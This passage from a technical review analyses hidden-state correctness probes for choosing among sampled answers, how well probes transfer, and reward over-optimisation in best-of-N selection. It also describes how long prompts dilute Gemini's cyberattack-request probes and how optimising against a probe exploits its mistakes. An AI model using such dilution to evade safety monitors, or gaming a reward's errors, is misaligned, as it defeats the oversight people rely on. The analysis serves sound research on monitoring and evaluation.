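Suppose three sequences have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, the procedure always accepts the first when it is drawn, the second with probability e^(−1) = 0.37, and the third with probability e^(−6) = 0.0025. Dividing these acceptance probabilities by their sum, 1.37, gives selection probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. The average score is then 0.872 and the KL divergence from choosing uniformly is 0.50, so the objective is 0.872 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.82. Always selecting the first sequence raises the average score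 to 0.9, but it also raises the KL divergence to log 3 = 1.10, which lowers the objective to 0.79. With β = 0.001, the second sequence's acceptance probability is e^(−100), so the method almost always selects the first, as best-of-N would.

The published formula weights each of the N candidates by its original probability as well as its score, whereas the procedure first picks among them with equal probability. The procedure is sounder, because high-probability sequences already appear more often among the samples, and weighting them again would count their probability twice. The loop is also optional, since a program that has all N scores can compute the selection probabilities directly and draw once.

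With one answer per question, this is the same exponential weighting as in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which proves that the selected samples approach the ideal weighted distribution as the number of candidates grows. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common way of training models on a reward, targets the same ideal distribution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore uses this distribution as an idealised stand-in for such training, reweighting a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt.

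LTO normally samples only N = 20 sequences, so it changes their probabilities much less than its formula allows. Scores run from 0 to 1, so at β = 0.1 the ideal distribution could make a rare high-scoring sequence up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. As with best-of-N, sampling caps the increase at a factor of N, here 20, whatever the value of β.

### Results with Huginn

The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly with 20 samples per question. GSM-Symbolic contains new problems generated from GSM8K templates. One comparison method is based on how confident the model is, and another has the model evaluate its answers in words. CoE-R and CoE-C are hand-designed formulas that score a sequence of hidden states without training.

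| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 32.6 | 26.5 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.3 | 26.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Confidence score | 34.2 | 28.1 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 28.8 |
| Verbal self-evaluation | 26.2 | 19.3 | 51.8 | 50.5 | 22.6 |
| CoE-R | 33.0 | 25.9 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 27.6 |
| CoE-C | 32.4 | 25.6 | 51.6 | 50.7 | 28.0 |
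| Vote weighted by classifier | 37.5 | 30.1 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| LTO | 38.5 | 30.5 | 53.8 | 51.7 | 29.9 |

LTO scores highest on every dataset, and Du and colleagues report all five improvements as statistically significant. The gains are modest outside GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. On MBPP, LTO solved about ten more of the 483 test problems than generating a single answer did, and about five more than the best method without the classifier. Most of the benefit comes from the classifier rather than the selection rule, since a vote weighted by the classifier's scores is within a point of LTO on every dataset.

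Accuracy rose steadily as the number of samples increased from 1 to 20, with a clear gain from just two. Results for so few samples provide little evidence about over-optimisation, because the text verifier of Cobbe and colleagues began to lose accuracy only with more than 400 candidates. LTO also beat a single answer at every β from 0.001 to 0.1, but over most of that range it is close to best-of-N. In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, β = 0.01 gives the top sequence more than 99.99% of the probability. The experiments therefore don't show whether the softer choice is better than always taking the top-scoring sequence.

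### Results with ordinary models

An ordinary model has no repeated block, so Du and colleagues treat its layers as the steps of the sequence. Each layer's states, averaged over tokens, form one vector. To make the samples differ, they put a new randomly chosen worked example into the prompt each time. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer, a majority vote and LTO, in that order.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
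|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 12.4 / 20.9 / 25.2 | 29.7 / 46.9 / 55.2 | 46.4 / 52.1 / 60.2 | 24.4 / 24.0 / 30.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.3 / 27.5 / 38.9 | 47.3 / 59.8 / 77.6 | 39.9 / 49.3 / 60.6 | 18.9 / 19.3 / 23.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 30.6 / 41.7 / 53.4 | 52.1 / 61.2 / 79.1 | 39.8 / 50.1 / 65.0 | 24.7 / 26.3 / 32.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.8 / 52.9 / 56.5 | 54.8 / 62.4 / 77.1 | 67.1 / 68.7 / 70.8 | 31.5 / 33.4 / 38.8 |
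| Llama-3-8B | 78.4 / 80.1 / 85.9 | not reported | 74.2 / 78.6 / 79.0 | 56.0 / 57.0 / 60.0 |

These gains are several times larger than Huginn's, partly because the samples disagree more. A majority vote raises Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.8% to 52.9% but raises Huginn's by less than a point, which suggests that Huginn's samples mostly repeat the same answer. The changing prompts complicate the comparison, however, because each candidate comes with its own worked example, and the answer's hidden states can carry information from that example. The classifier may therefore be partly learning which examples help, and LTO may be choosing a good prompt as well as a good answer.

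Qwen-3-4B, a newer and smaller model, improved from 55.2% to 61.9% on MATH and from 34.7% to 49.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama-3-8B gained 10.8 points on MATH and 4.2 on GPQA. On CommonsenseQA, however, LTO with Llama-3-8B beat a majority vote by only 0.4 points.

The pooled AUROC predicts these differences poorly. It was 0.987 on SVAMP with Huginn, where LTO gained 2.1 points, but only 0.738 on CommonsenseQA with Llama-2-7B, where LTO gained 20.7. Classification accuracy can also be misleading. The classifier for OLMo-7B classified 89.6% of GSM8K samples correctly, but OLMo answers only 12.4% of those questions correctly, so labelling every answer wrong would be about 87.6% accurate.

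### How often selection succeeds where it can matter

Choosing among samples for a question can change the result only if some are right and some are wrong. Du and colleagues counted how often this happened for Huginn on SVAMP, with 32 repeats and 20 samples per question. Of the 1,000 test questions, 454 had only wrong answers, 486 had only right ones, and 60 had both. No rule for selecting from these samples can therefore exceed an accuracy of (486 + 60)/1,000, or 54.6%.

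These counts give an estimate of how well LTO does on the 60 mixed questions. LTO answered 539 questions correctly in this test (53.9%). Subtracting the 486 that any rule would get right leaves 53 of the 60, or 88%. The same subtraction gives 31 of 60 for a single answer and 25 of 60 for a majority vote. Du and colleagues also ran the test with 16 and 24 repeats, which allows the same estimate.

| Repeats | All wrong | All right | Mixed | Single answer, on mixed | Majority vote, on mixed | LTO, on mixed |
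|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 427 | 437 | 136 | 49% | 47% | 90% |
| 24 | 446 | 468 | 86 | 55% | 52% | 94% |
| 32 | 454 | 486 | 60 | 52% | 42% | 88% |

The classifier can clearly distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which its pooled AUROC could not show. Its within-question AUROC could still be well below 0.987 without hurting the results. If a typical mixed question had ten right and ten wrong answers with normally distributed scores, a within-question AUROC of about 0.75 would be enough for the top-scoring answer to be right 88% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the real mixtures are surely less even.

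On SVAMP at 32 repeats, a perfect scorer would get only seven more questions right out of 1,000, so Huginn's lack of variety holds LTO back much more than the classifier's mistakes do. More repeats make this worse. LTO's accuracy falls from 56.0% at 16 repeats to 53.9% at 32, although the accuracy of a single answer rises slightly. On GSM8K, LTO's accuracy falls further, from 43.4% to 37.8%.

Du and colleagues suggest that the model may be overthinking, but Huginn's design offers a simpler explanation. Geiping and colleagues found that the loop follows similar paths from different starting noise and often settles at the same point, which they wanted because it makes the loop stable. But LTO's samples differ because of the starting noise, and each extra repeat gives the loop more time to erase that difference.

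Stopping at 16 repeats also takes less compute and usually less memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a study of looped models for programming, points out that each additional repeat requires a full pass through the shared block, and that the memory for earlier tokens normally grows with the number of repeats. Going from 32 repeats to 16 cuts the layers that each token passes through from 132 to 68. When a developer plans to select among samples, the best number of repeats may therefore be lower than the number that gives the best single answer.

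### Transfer between datasets, and cost

Du and colleagues also trained a classifier on one dataset and used it to select answers on another. Accuracy was still higher than with a single answer, even when the two datasets covered very different subjects. For example, a classifier trained on CommonsenseQA improved results on all three mathematics sets. One classifier trained on all the datasets did about as well as the specialised ones.

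GSM-Symbolic has no training questions of its own, so the main results for it already use the GSM8K classifier. That classifier raised accuracy by 4.0 points on GSM-Symbolic and 5.9 on GSM8K. This is a mild test of transfer, because the two sets share their problem types. The transfer from everyday knowledge to arithmetic is more surprising, particularly since the CommonsenseQA classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.671 on CommonsenseQA. It is unlikely to have learned to check arithmetic from such questions. It may have learned a general sign of error, such as hidden states that have not settled, which would fit Du and colleagues' observation that incorrect samples are more scattered. All these tests applied the classifier to the same model whose hidden states it was trained on.

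Scoring adds almost nothing to the running time. On one A100 graphics processor, Huginn took 39.5 seconds to answer a GSM8K question and the classifier took 0.076 seconds to score the result. Sampling twenty answers requires twenty times the computation of sampling one, and takes about 13 minutes if the processor generates them one at a time. Du and colleagues note that the samples can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

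Generating the classifier's training data probably takes much longer than fitting the classifier, even if the answers are generated in batches. Fitting took 0.85 hours for GSM8K, 4.19 hours for SVAMP and 6.12 hours for all the datasets combined, with about 10 gigabytes of memory. Huginn takes 39.5 seconds to generate each training answer, so the 37,000 answers for GSM8K would take about 410 hours one at a time. Batching would shorten this considerably.

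### A bound that rarely applies

Du and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy an imperfect classifier can cost. Let r* be a perfect reward, equal to 1 for every correct sequence and 0 for every incorrect one. If the learned reward r differs from r* by at most ε on every sampled sequence, then

|accuracy using r − accuracy using r*| ≤ √(4ε/β),

where both accuracies come from exponential weighting with the same β.

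The proof compares the selection probabilities under the two rewards. Since r* is never more than 1, the gap in accuracy is at most the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, this sum is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the two distributions. The KL divergence is at most 2ε/β, because an error of ε shifts each exponent r/β by at most ε/β and the logarithm of the normalising constant by at most the same amount. The gap in accuracy is therefore at most √(4ε/β).

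The mathematics is correct, but the bound is almost always too loose to be useful. Two accuracies can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if 4ε/β is below 1. With β = 0.1, ε must be below 0.025, so the classifier has to give every correct sample a score above 0.975 and every incorrect sample a score below 0.025. With β = 0.001, ε must be below 0.00025. A single misclassified sample has an error of at least 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the bound then allows a gap of about 4.5 or more. A slightly more careful first step halves the bound to √(ε/β), so that at β = 0.1 ε only has to be below 0.1, but one misclassified sample still makes the bound uninformative.

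Du and colleagues argue that ε is small in practice because the AUROC is high. This doesn't follow, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier that gave 0.51 to every correct sample and 0.49 to every incorrect one would have a perfect AUROC of 1 and an ε of 0.49. The reported accuracies also point to large errors, as Huginn's classifier misjudged 18% of the test samples on GSM8K and 4% on SVAMP. Du and colleagues also cite general theorems about how classifiers perform on new data, but those theorems limit the average error, and this bound needs a limit on the worst error.

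Increasing β tightens the bound only by weakening selection. With β = 1, even a perfect reward makes each correct sample only e (about 2.7) times as likely to be selected as an incorrect one. If half the samples for a question are correct, accuracy would rise from 50% to just 73%.

The bound also doesn't guarantee improvement, because it measures the distance to a perfect reward and doesn't involve the original model's accuracy. For example, if only the sequence scored 0.3 is correct among the earlier three (0.9, 0.8 and 0.3), a random choice is right a third of the time, while LTO with β = 0.1 is right 0.2% of the time. LTO therefore can't be guaranteed to improve the expected rate of correct answers for an arbitrary classifier, although Du and colleagues describe it as theoretically guaranteed to improve that rate. The evidence that LTO helps comes from the experiments.

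### When every sample is wrong

Du and colleagues acknowledge that LTO leaves the model unchanged, so it can't help when every sampled answer is wrong. With 32 repeats, this happens on 454 of the 1,000 SVAMP questions, while a better classifier could still get only seven more right. They also note that the reward measures only correctness, and suggest testing whether hidden states reveal other qualities, such as safety or helpfulness.

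They propose to remedy this by training the model on the classifier's reward, using preference-based reinforcement learning. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) points out that when a model reasons in hidden states, one sampled answer gives reinforcement learning only a noisy estimate of how useful the hidden reasoning was. Its method keeps the hidden reasoning fixed, samples several answers from it and averages their rewards. Training on the classifier's reward could make correct answers likely on questions where the model now almost never produces one, but it would also remove the limit that sampling puts on sequences the classifier overrates.

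## Does a correctness probe still work on new tasks and longer inputs?

A correctness probe usually keeps part of its accuracy on tasks that resemble its training data, but often does little better than guessing on tasks that need different skills. Some probes transfer more widely because they detect how hard a question is, which doesn't help choose among answers to the same question. Probes that average over tokens can fail almost completely when the input becomes much longer.

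### Good selection, poor transfer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, film roles, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. The probes worked best when they read the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With the instruction-tuned Mistral model, AUROC on the mathematics set was 0.92 at the last token of the answer and 0.74 at the last token of the whole response.

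Orgad and colleagues then used the probes for best-of-N selection, with 30 answers per question. Accuracy rose on all three datasets. The gain reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer or produced many different ones. It was minimal on trivia questions that the model mostly got right.

The probes did much worse on datasets they had not trained on. Most AUROCs stayed above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, a simple score that needs no training. When they did, the training and test datasets mainly called for similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. If anything, these results overstate how well the probes transfer, because Orgad and colleagues chose the token and layer that suited the test dataset. The test also used only one answer per question, so it measured how well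 the probes ranked answers to different questions. It did not measure whether the ability to choose among 30 answers to the same question transfers.

Orgad and colleagues also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so 0.2 counts as 0.8. This is reasonable when testing whether the hidden states contain the information, but a reward with an AUROC of 0.2 would usually score wrong answers above correct ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports such reversals. A probe trained on one set of factual questions had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47, depending on the model, on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers. A probe refitted to HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the first probe's. Training on several datasets at once raised AUROC on unseen science questions by 0.24 to 0.42 in three instruction-tuned models.

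Correctness probes can transfer well between closely related tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well for deciding when to abandon attempts at olympiad problems as a probe trained on those problems. For programming, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found better transfer from hard problems to easy ones than from easy to hard. Transfer also depends on the language model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label when tested on new datasets, while probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than that guess on average.

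### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They averaged these states over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and again over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction w, and the score of a new hidden state h is

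score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖,

where m is the midpoint between the averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. They fitted the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a general-purpose numerical summary of the question's text, which contains nothing from the model under test. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

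| Test set | Hidden-state probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text classifier was slightly better on TriviaQA, but the probe transferred much better to three of the new sets. The hidden state therefore contains information about whether this particular model will answer correctly that is not in the wording of the question. The probe failed on GSM8K, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take to mean that factual and arithmetic correctness have separate directions. However, the same probe did well on simple sums, so it more likely failed because GSM8K requires reasoning in several steps than because it involves arithmetic.

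A question-only probe gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't help choose between them. This probe still scored above 0.8 on two unfamiliar datasets. Testing on held-out tasks can reveal that a probe has learned the quirks of one dataset, but not that it has learned question difficulty, because every dataset has easier and harder questions. Detecting that requires comparing answers to the same question. Du and colleagues' transfer tests with the Huginn classifier did both, since they measured selection accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

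Much of the signal in ordinary correctness probes is present before the model starts answering. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, Orgad and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer on TriviaQA, and 0.72 and 0.92 on mathematics. About three quarters of the margin over guessing (0.5) was therefore present by the end of the question on TriviaQA, and about half on mathematics. Zhou and colleagues' token-probability scores were also much better at comparing answers to different questions than answers to the same question. With one of these scores, a correct answer outscored an incorrect one 80.1% of the time across different questions and 58.3% of the time within the same question.

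Bulut tested whether the start of a solution helps predict success better than the question alone. A baseline that used only the problem's difficulty rating, topic and simple text counts, along with the model's name, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the solution, including some from hidden states, raised it to 0.85. The uncertainty interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

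Bulut also tried to remove difficulty from the probe's input by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training. The within-question AUROC was then 0.49 after four tokens and 0.56 after 32. Some information about the individual attempt appears early, but it is weak on average.

### Transfer between collections of similar questions

Even a signal for difficulty may not carry over to questions from a different source. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested question-only probes that predict whether Gemma-3-4B's upcoming answer will be wrong. They used nine collections of medical questions and five of reading-comprehension questions. The table gives average AUROC.

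| Training data | Medical | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the test | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| One other collection | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other collections | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| All others, 250 random coordinates | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| All others, 250 selected coordinates | 0.689 | 0.807 |

Training on many collections made up for the lack of data from the target. Reducing the hidden state from 2,560 coordinates to 250 helped further. Choosing the coordinates at random gave most of that gain, so it came mainly from fitting fewer parameters, not from finding coordinates that mean the same thing everywhere. For the medical questions, Jafar and colleagues' best rule favoured coordinates that separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in every training collection. Only 10.7% of the coordinates it chose were associated with correctness in the same direction in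 all eight collections. The others were associated with errors in some collections and with correct answers in others, which helps to explain why a probe trained on a single collection can fail.

Pooling did not help probes transfer between kinds of task. Probes trained on medical questions and tested on reading comprehension, or the reverse, had an average AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level.

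Jafar and colleagues also tried an adjustment that needs no labels. It rescales the training data so that its coordinates vary together as they do in the new collection. This matches the overall shape of the data but does not guarantee that the direction for errors matches too. The adjustment raised AUROC from 0.657 to 0.691 for one medical probe, but it made the reading-comprehension probes worse.

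### Length, timing and other shortcuts

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty and topic, but the answers can still differ in length, format and phrasing, which a probe can use as shortcuts. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, one such difference was when each answer stated its result. The probe picked the correct answer in 76% of the pairs where the incorrect answer stated its result first, but in only 52% of the others. Splitting the pairs by the suspected feature reveals such a shortcut, and so does comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only surface features.

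Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word correctly described the answer. They balanced the four combinations of answer correctness and added word, so that answer length alone does not predict the label.

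These probes were trained on TriviaQA for three small models and tested on two other datasets. The new labels gave a higher AUROC than ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels in five of the six tests. The largest gain was with Gemma-2-2B on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65. On TriviaQA, the ordinary labels did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if training on them had led the probe to learn features specific to that dataset.

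A probe can still use shortcuts despite the balancing. If correct answers tend to be short, it can learn that "True" is usually right for short answers and "False" for long ones. It then predicts the new label as accurately as length predicts correctness. Bhandari and colleagues used a small non-linear network, which can learn this combination. As they acknowledge, their two kinds of probe also read hidden states at different tokens, so some of the gain may come from the token position.

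Studies disagree about whether more complex probes transfer better. In Bhandari and colleagues' tests, the non-linear probe beat every linear one in five of six cases. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets and found that more complex probes generally transferred worse. Bhandari and colleagues had at least 643,000 training examples per model, which may have reduced overfitting in their non-linear probe. Srey and colleagues also found that raw hidden states lost much of their advantage on new datasets, while simpler measures, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, kept more of their accuracy.

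### How long inputs dilute an average

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied how prompt length affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like correctness probes, these probes must combine many token scores into one. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts surrounded a request with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

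The simplest probe averages its token scores. If 50 harmful tokens score 6 each and all others score −1, a 100-token prompt has an average of 2.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 tokens barely affect the average, which is −1.0.

An attention probe instead uses a weighted average, with learned weights that favour the relevant tokens, but a long enough prompt still dilutes them. If each harmful token weighs 148 times as much as an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens hold 99% of the weight in the short prompt but less than 1% in the long one.

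Taking the maximum score avoids dilution because extra text can't lower it. One version takes the highest token score, and another averages the scores in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table gives error rates in percent.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
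| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest window average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Highest token score | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Attention in training, highest token score in use | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would trigger it 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Averaging over a short window reduces the effect of a single extreme token, which probably explains why that design handled both problems well. Training on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the cost.

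SWIFT's gated average can also be diluted, because its gates can't exceed 1. If the end marker has a gate of 1 and every other token has a gate of 0.05, the marker has 6% of the weight in a 300-token answer but only 0.2% in a 10,000-token one. Guo and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens, so their results don't cover answers that long. Li and Zhu's probe for a model that deliberates at length improved greatly when the probe skipped the deliberation, which is consistent with dilution. Srey and colleagues found that probes were often less accurate when prompts asked for reasoning than when they asked for a direct answer, though the effect varied by model and task.

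Taking the maximum score makes sense for detecting harmful prompts, because one harmful passage makes the whole prompt harmful. It is less suited to correctness, because a solution can contain a convincing passage and still be wrong. Orgad and colleagues' method of locating the answer and reading the hidden states there seems a better fit, provided the response states its answer in an identifiable place.

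### New prompts and updated models

A probe can also fail when the questions stay the same but the hidden states change. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe to read category labels from the hidden state at the end of a prompt. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, was between 0.77 and 0.83 with the original prompt. After the prompt was adapted to the task, the same probe scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding of the same length caused a similar loss, so some of the drop may come from the change in length rather than the new instructions.

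Updating a model can shift a probe's scores while barely changing how well they rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold of each harmful-request probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probes to new versions of the models they were trained on. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test. An update that raises every score by the same amount pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold without changing the ranking.

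Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a change that preserves that order would not affect it. A system that rejects answers below a fixed score would need recalibration. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using the scores of stored harmless prompts, which requires no new labels. In the nine tests of their first phase, this returned the false-alarm rate to its target.

Recalibration can't repair a ranking that has deteriorated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes fitted on a base model can still work on its successors, but longer training can degrade them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe for information stated in the prompt while reinforcement learning trained the model to write code. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes refitted at each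 stage ended at 0.792, so refitting avoided about half the loss. The training reward didn't depend on the probe, so the drop indicates how much a probe can deteriorate when no one is optimising its score.

### Shift that the optimiser creates

New datasets, longer inputs and routine updates change the data in ways that don't depend on the probe's score, so if they expose its mistakes, they do so by chance. A developer can usually measure how much worse the probe performs by labelling a random sample of the new data, and can then recalibrate or refit it.

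Optimisation shifts the data towards answers the probe scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it the highest possible score. A test on 500 random answers has a 61% chance of containing no such answer, and a single one would hardly change the AUROC. With the same task, prompt and model as in the test, best-of-1,000 sampling would return a flawed answer 63% of the time.

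Held-out tasks, within-question AUROC and recalibration all miss this problem if they use ordinary samples. To detect it, the developer has to label the answers that the optimiser selects or produces, and repeat the check as the optimisation becomes stronger. Training on the score can also move the model's hidden states away from what the probe detects, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) observed with a frozen harmfulness probe. Refitting the probe corrects it for the current model, but the next round of training can exploit the new probe's mistakes.

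## How selecting on an imperfect score goes wrong

Best-of-N works well only if the highest scores are reliable. If one answer in a hundred is wrong but outscores every correct one, accuracy rises with N at first and then collapses. Researchers have measured such declines with reward models that read text. There is much less evidence for reward models that read hidden states, partly because the main experiments stop at 64 candidates or fewer.

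### A rare error at the top of the ranking

Suppose each sampled answer has a 50% chance of being correct, a 49% chance of being wrong with a low score, and a 1% chance of being wrong with the highest possible score. Correct answers score in between. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer if none of the N samples is overrated and at least one is correct. The chance that none is overrated is 0.99^N. This includes a chance of 0.49^N that all the samples are low-scoring wrong answers, so

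accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

The table gives the chance, in percent, that best-of-N returns each kind of answer.

| N | Correct | Wrong, low score | Wrong, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 4 | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| 16 | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| 64 | 53 | 0 | 47 |
| 256 | 8 | 0 | 92 |

Accuracy peaks at 93% with N = 6. Up to that point, extra samples help mostly by raising the chance that at least one is correct. Beyond six, nearly every set of samples already contains a correct answer, so each new sample mainly adds another chance of drawing an overrated wrong answer.

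This score has an excellent within-question AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a correct answer outscores a wrong one to the same question 98% of the time. A second score might have an AUROC of only 0.75, with the scores of correct and wrong answers following overlapping bell curves of equal width. With this second score, best-of-4 is right about 73% of the time, well below 90%, but best-of-256 is right about 95% of the time. AUROC averages over all pairs of correct and wrong answers, whereas best-of-256 depends almost entirely on the top 1% or so of the scores.

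*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If two scores differ only in how often the top fraction δ of answers is correct, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N, or roughly Nδ when Nδ is small. A flaw in the top 1% can therefore lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at N = 4, but by up to 92 points at N = 256. The example reaches this limit, since making its top 1% of answers correct would raise accuracy by exactly 1 − 0.99^N, to 1 − 0.49^N.

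The example also assumes that overrated answers are equally common for every question. Suppose instead that they make up 10% of the samples for one question in ten and never occur for the others. They are still 1% of all samples, but accuracy at large N settles near 90%, because nine questions in ten are unaffected. Measured curves average over questions that differ in this way, so they usually fall less steeply than the one in the table.

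Accuracy also depends on whether overrated answers score higher than correct ones or only tie with them. With ties, accuracy in the example would level off at 0.50/0.51, or 98%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies the case of ties, using programs that either pass or fail a set of tests. More sampling does not make a passing program more likely to be correct, so the tests limit accuracy. The rate of false passes was closely related to a model's strength, and no amount of sampling from a weak model could match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When returning a wrong program was also penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

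### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of over-optimisation. Having people rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of answers written by a GPT-3 model, then trained smaller text reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

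They measured how far selection had moved from the original model by its KL divergence. For best-of-N, this depends only on N. Let u be the rank of an answer, from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer the model could write to 1 for the highest. Ordinary samples are spread evenly over u, while the best of N has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u over selected answers, and the average of log u is −1/N, so

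KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

using natural logarithms and assuming no ties. This gives 1.84 for N = 16, 3.17 for N = 64 and about 10 for N = 60,000. Each doubling of N adds at most 0.69.

With d = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gold model's scores well:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the original model. The constant α describes the initial gain and β the loss that grows with optimisation, and both are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at N ≈ 150 with a gain of 1.00. The gain is still 0.95 at N = 1,000 and falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

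Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards and a smaller β. More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely lowered the prediction error (from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693), while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. An answering model with 6 billion parameters benefited less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

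The gold model was also imperfect. One question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The curves therefore show how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, but the proxy may be even further from what people want.

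KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, because training can change a model in many ways that don't affect the score. Adding a KL penalty to training had about the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

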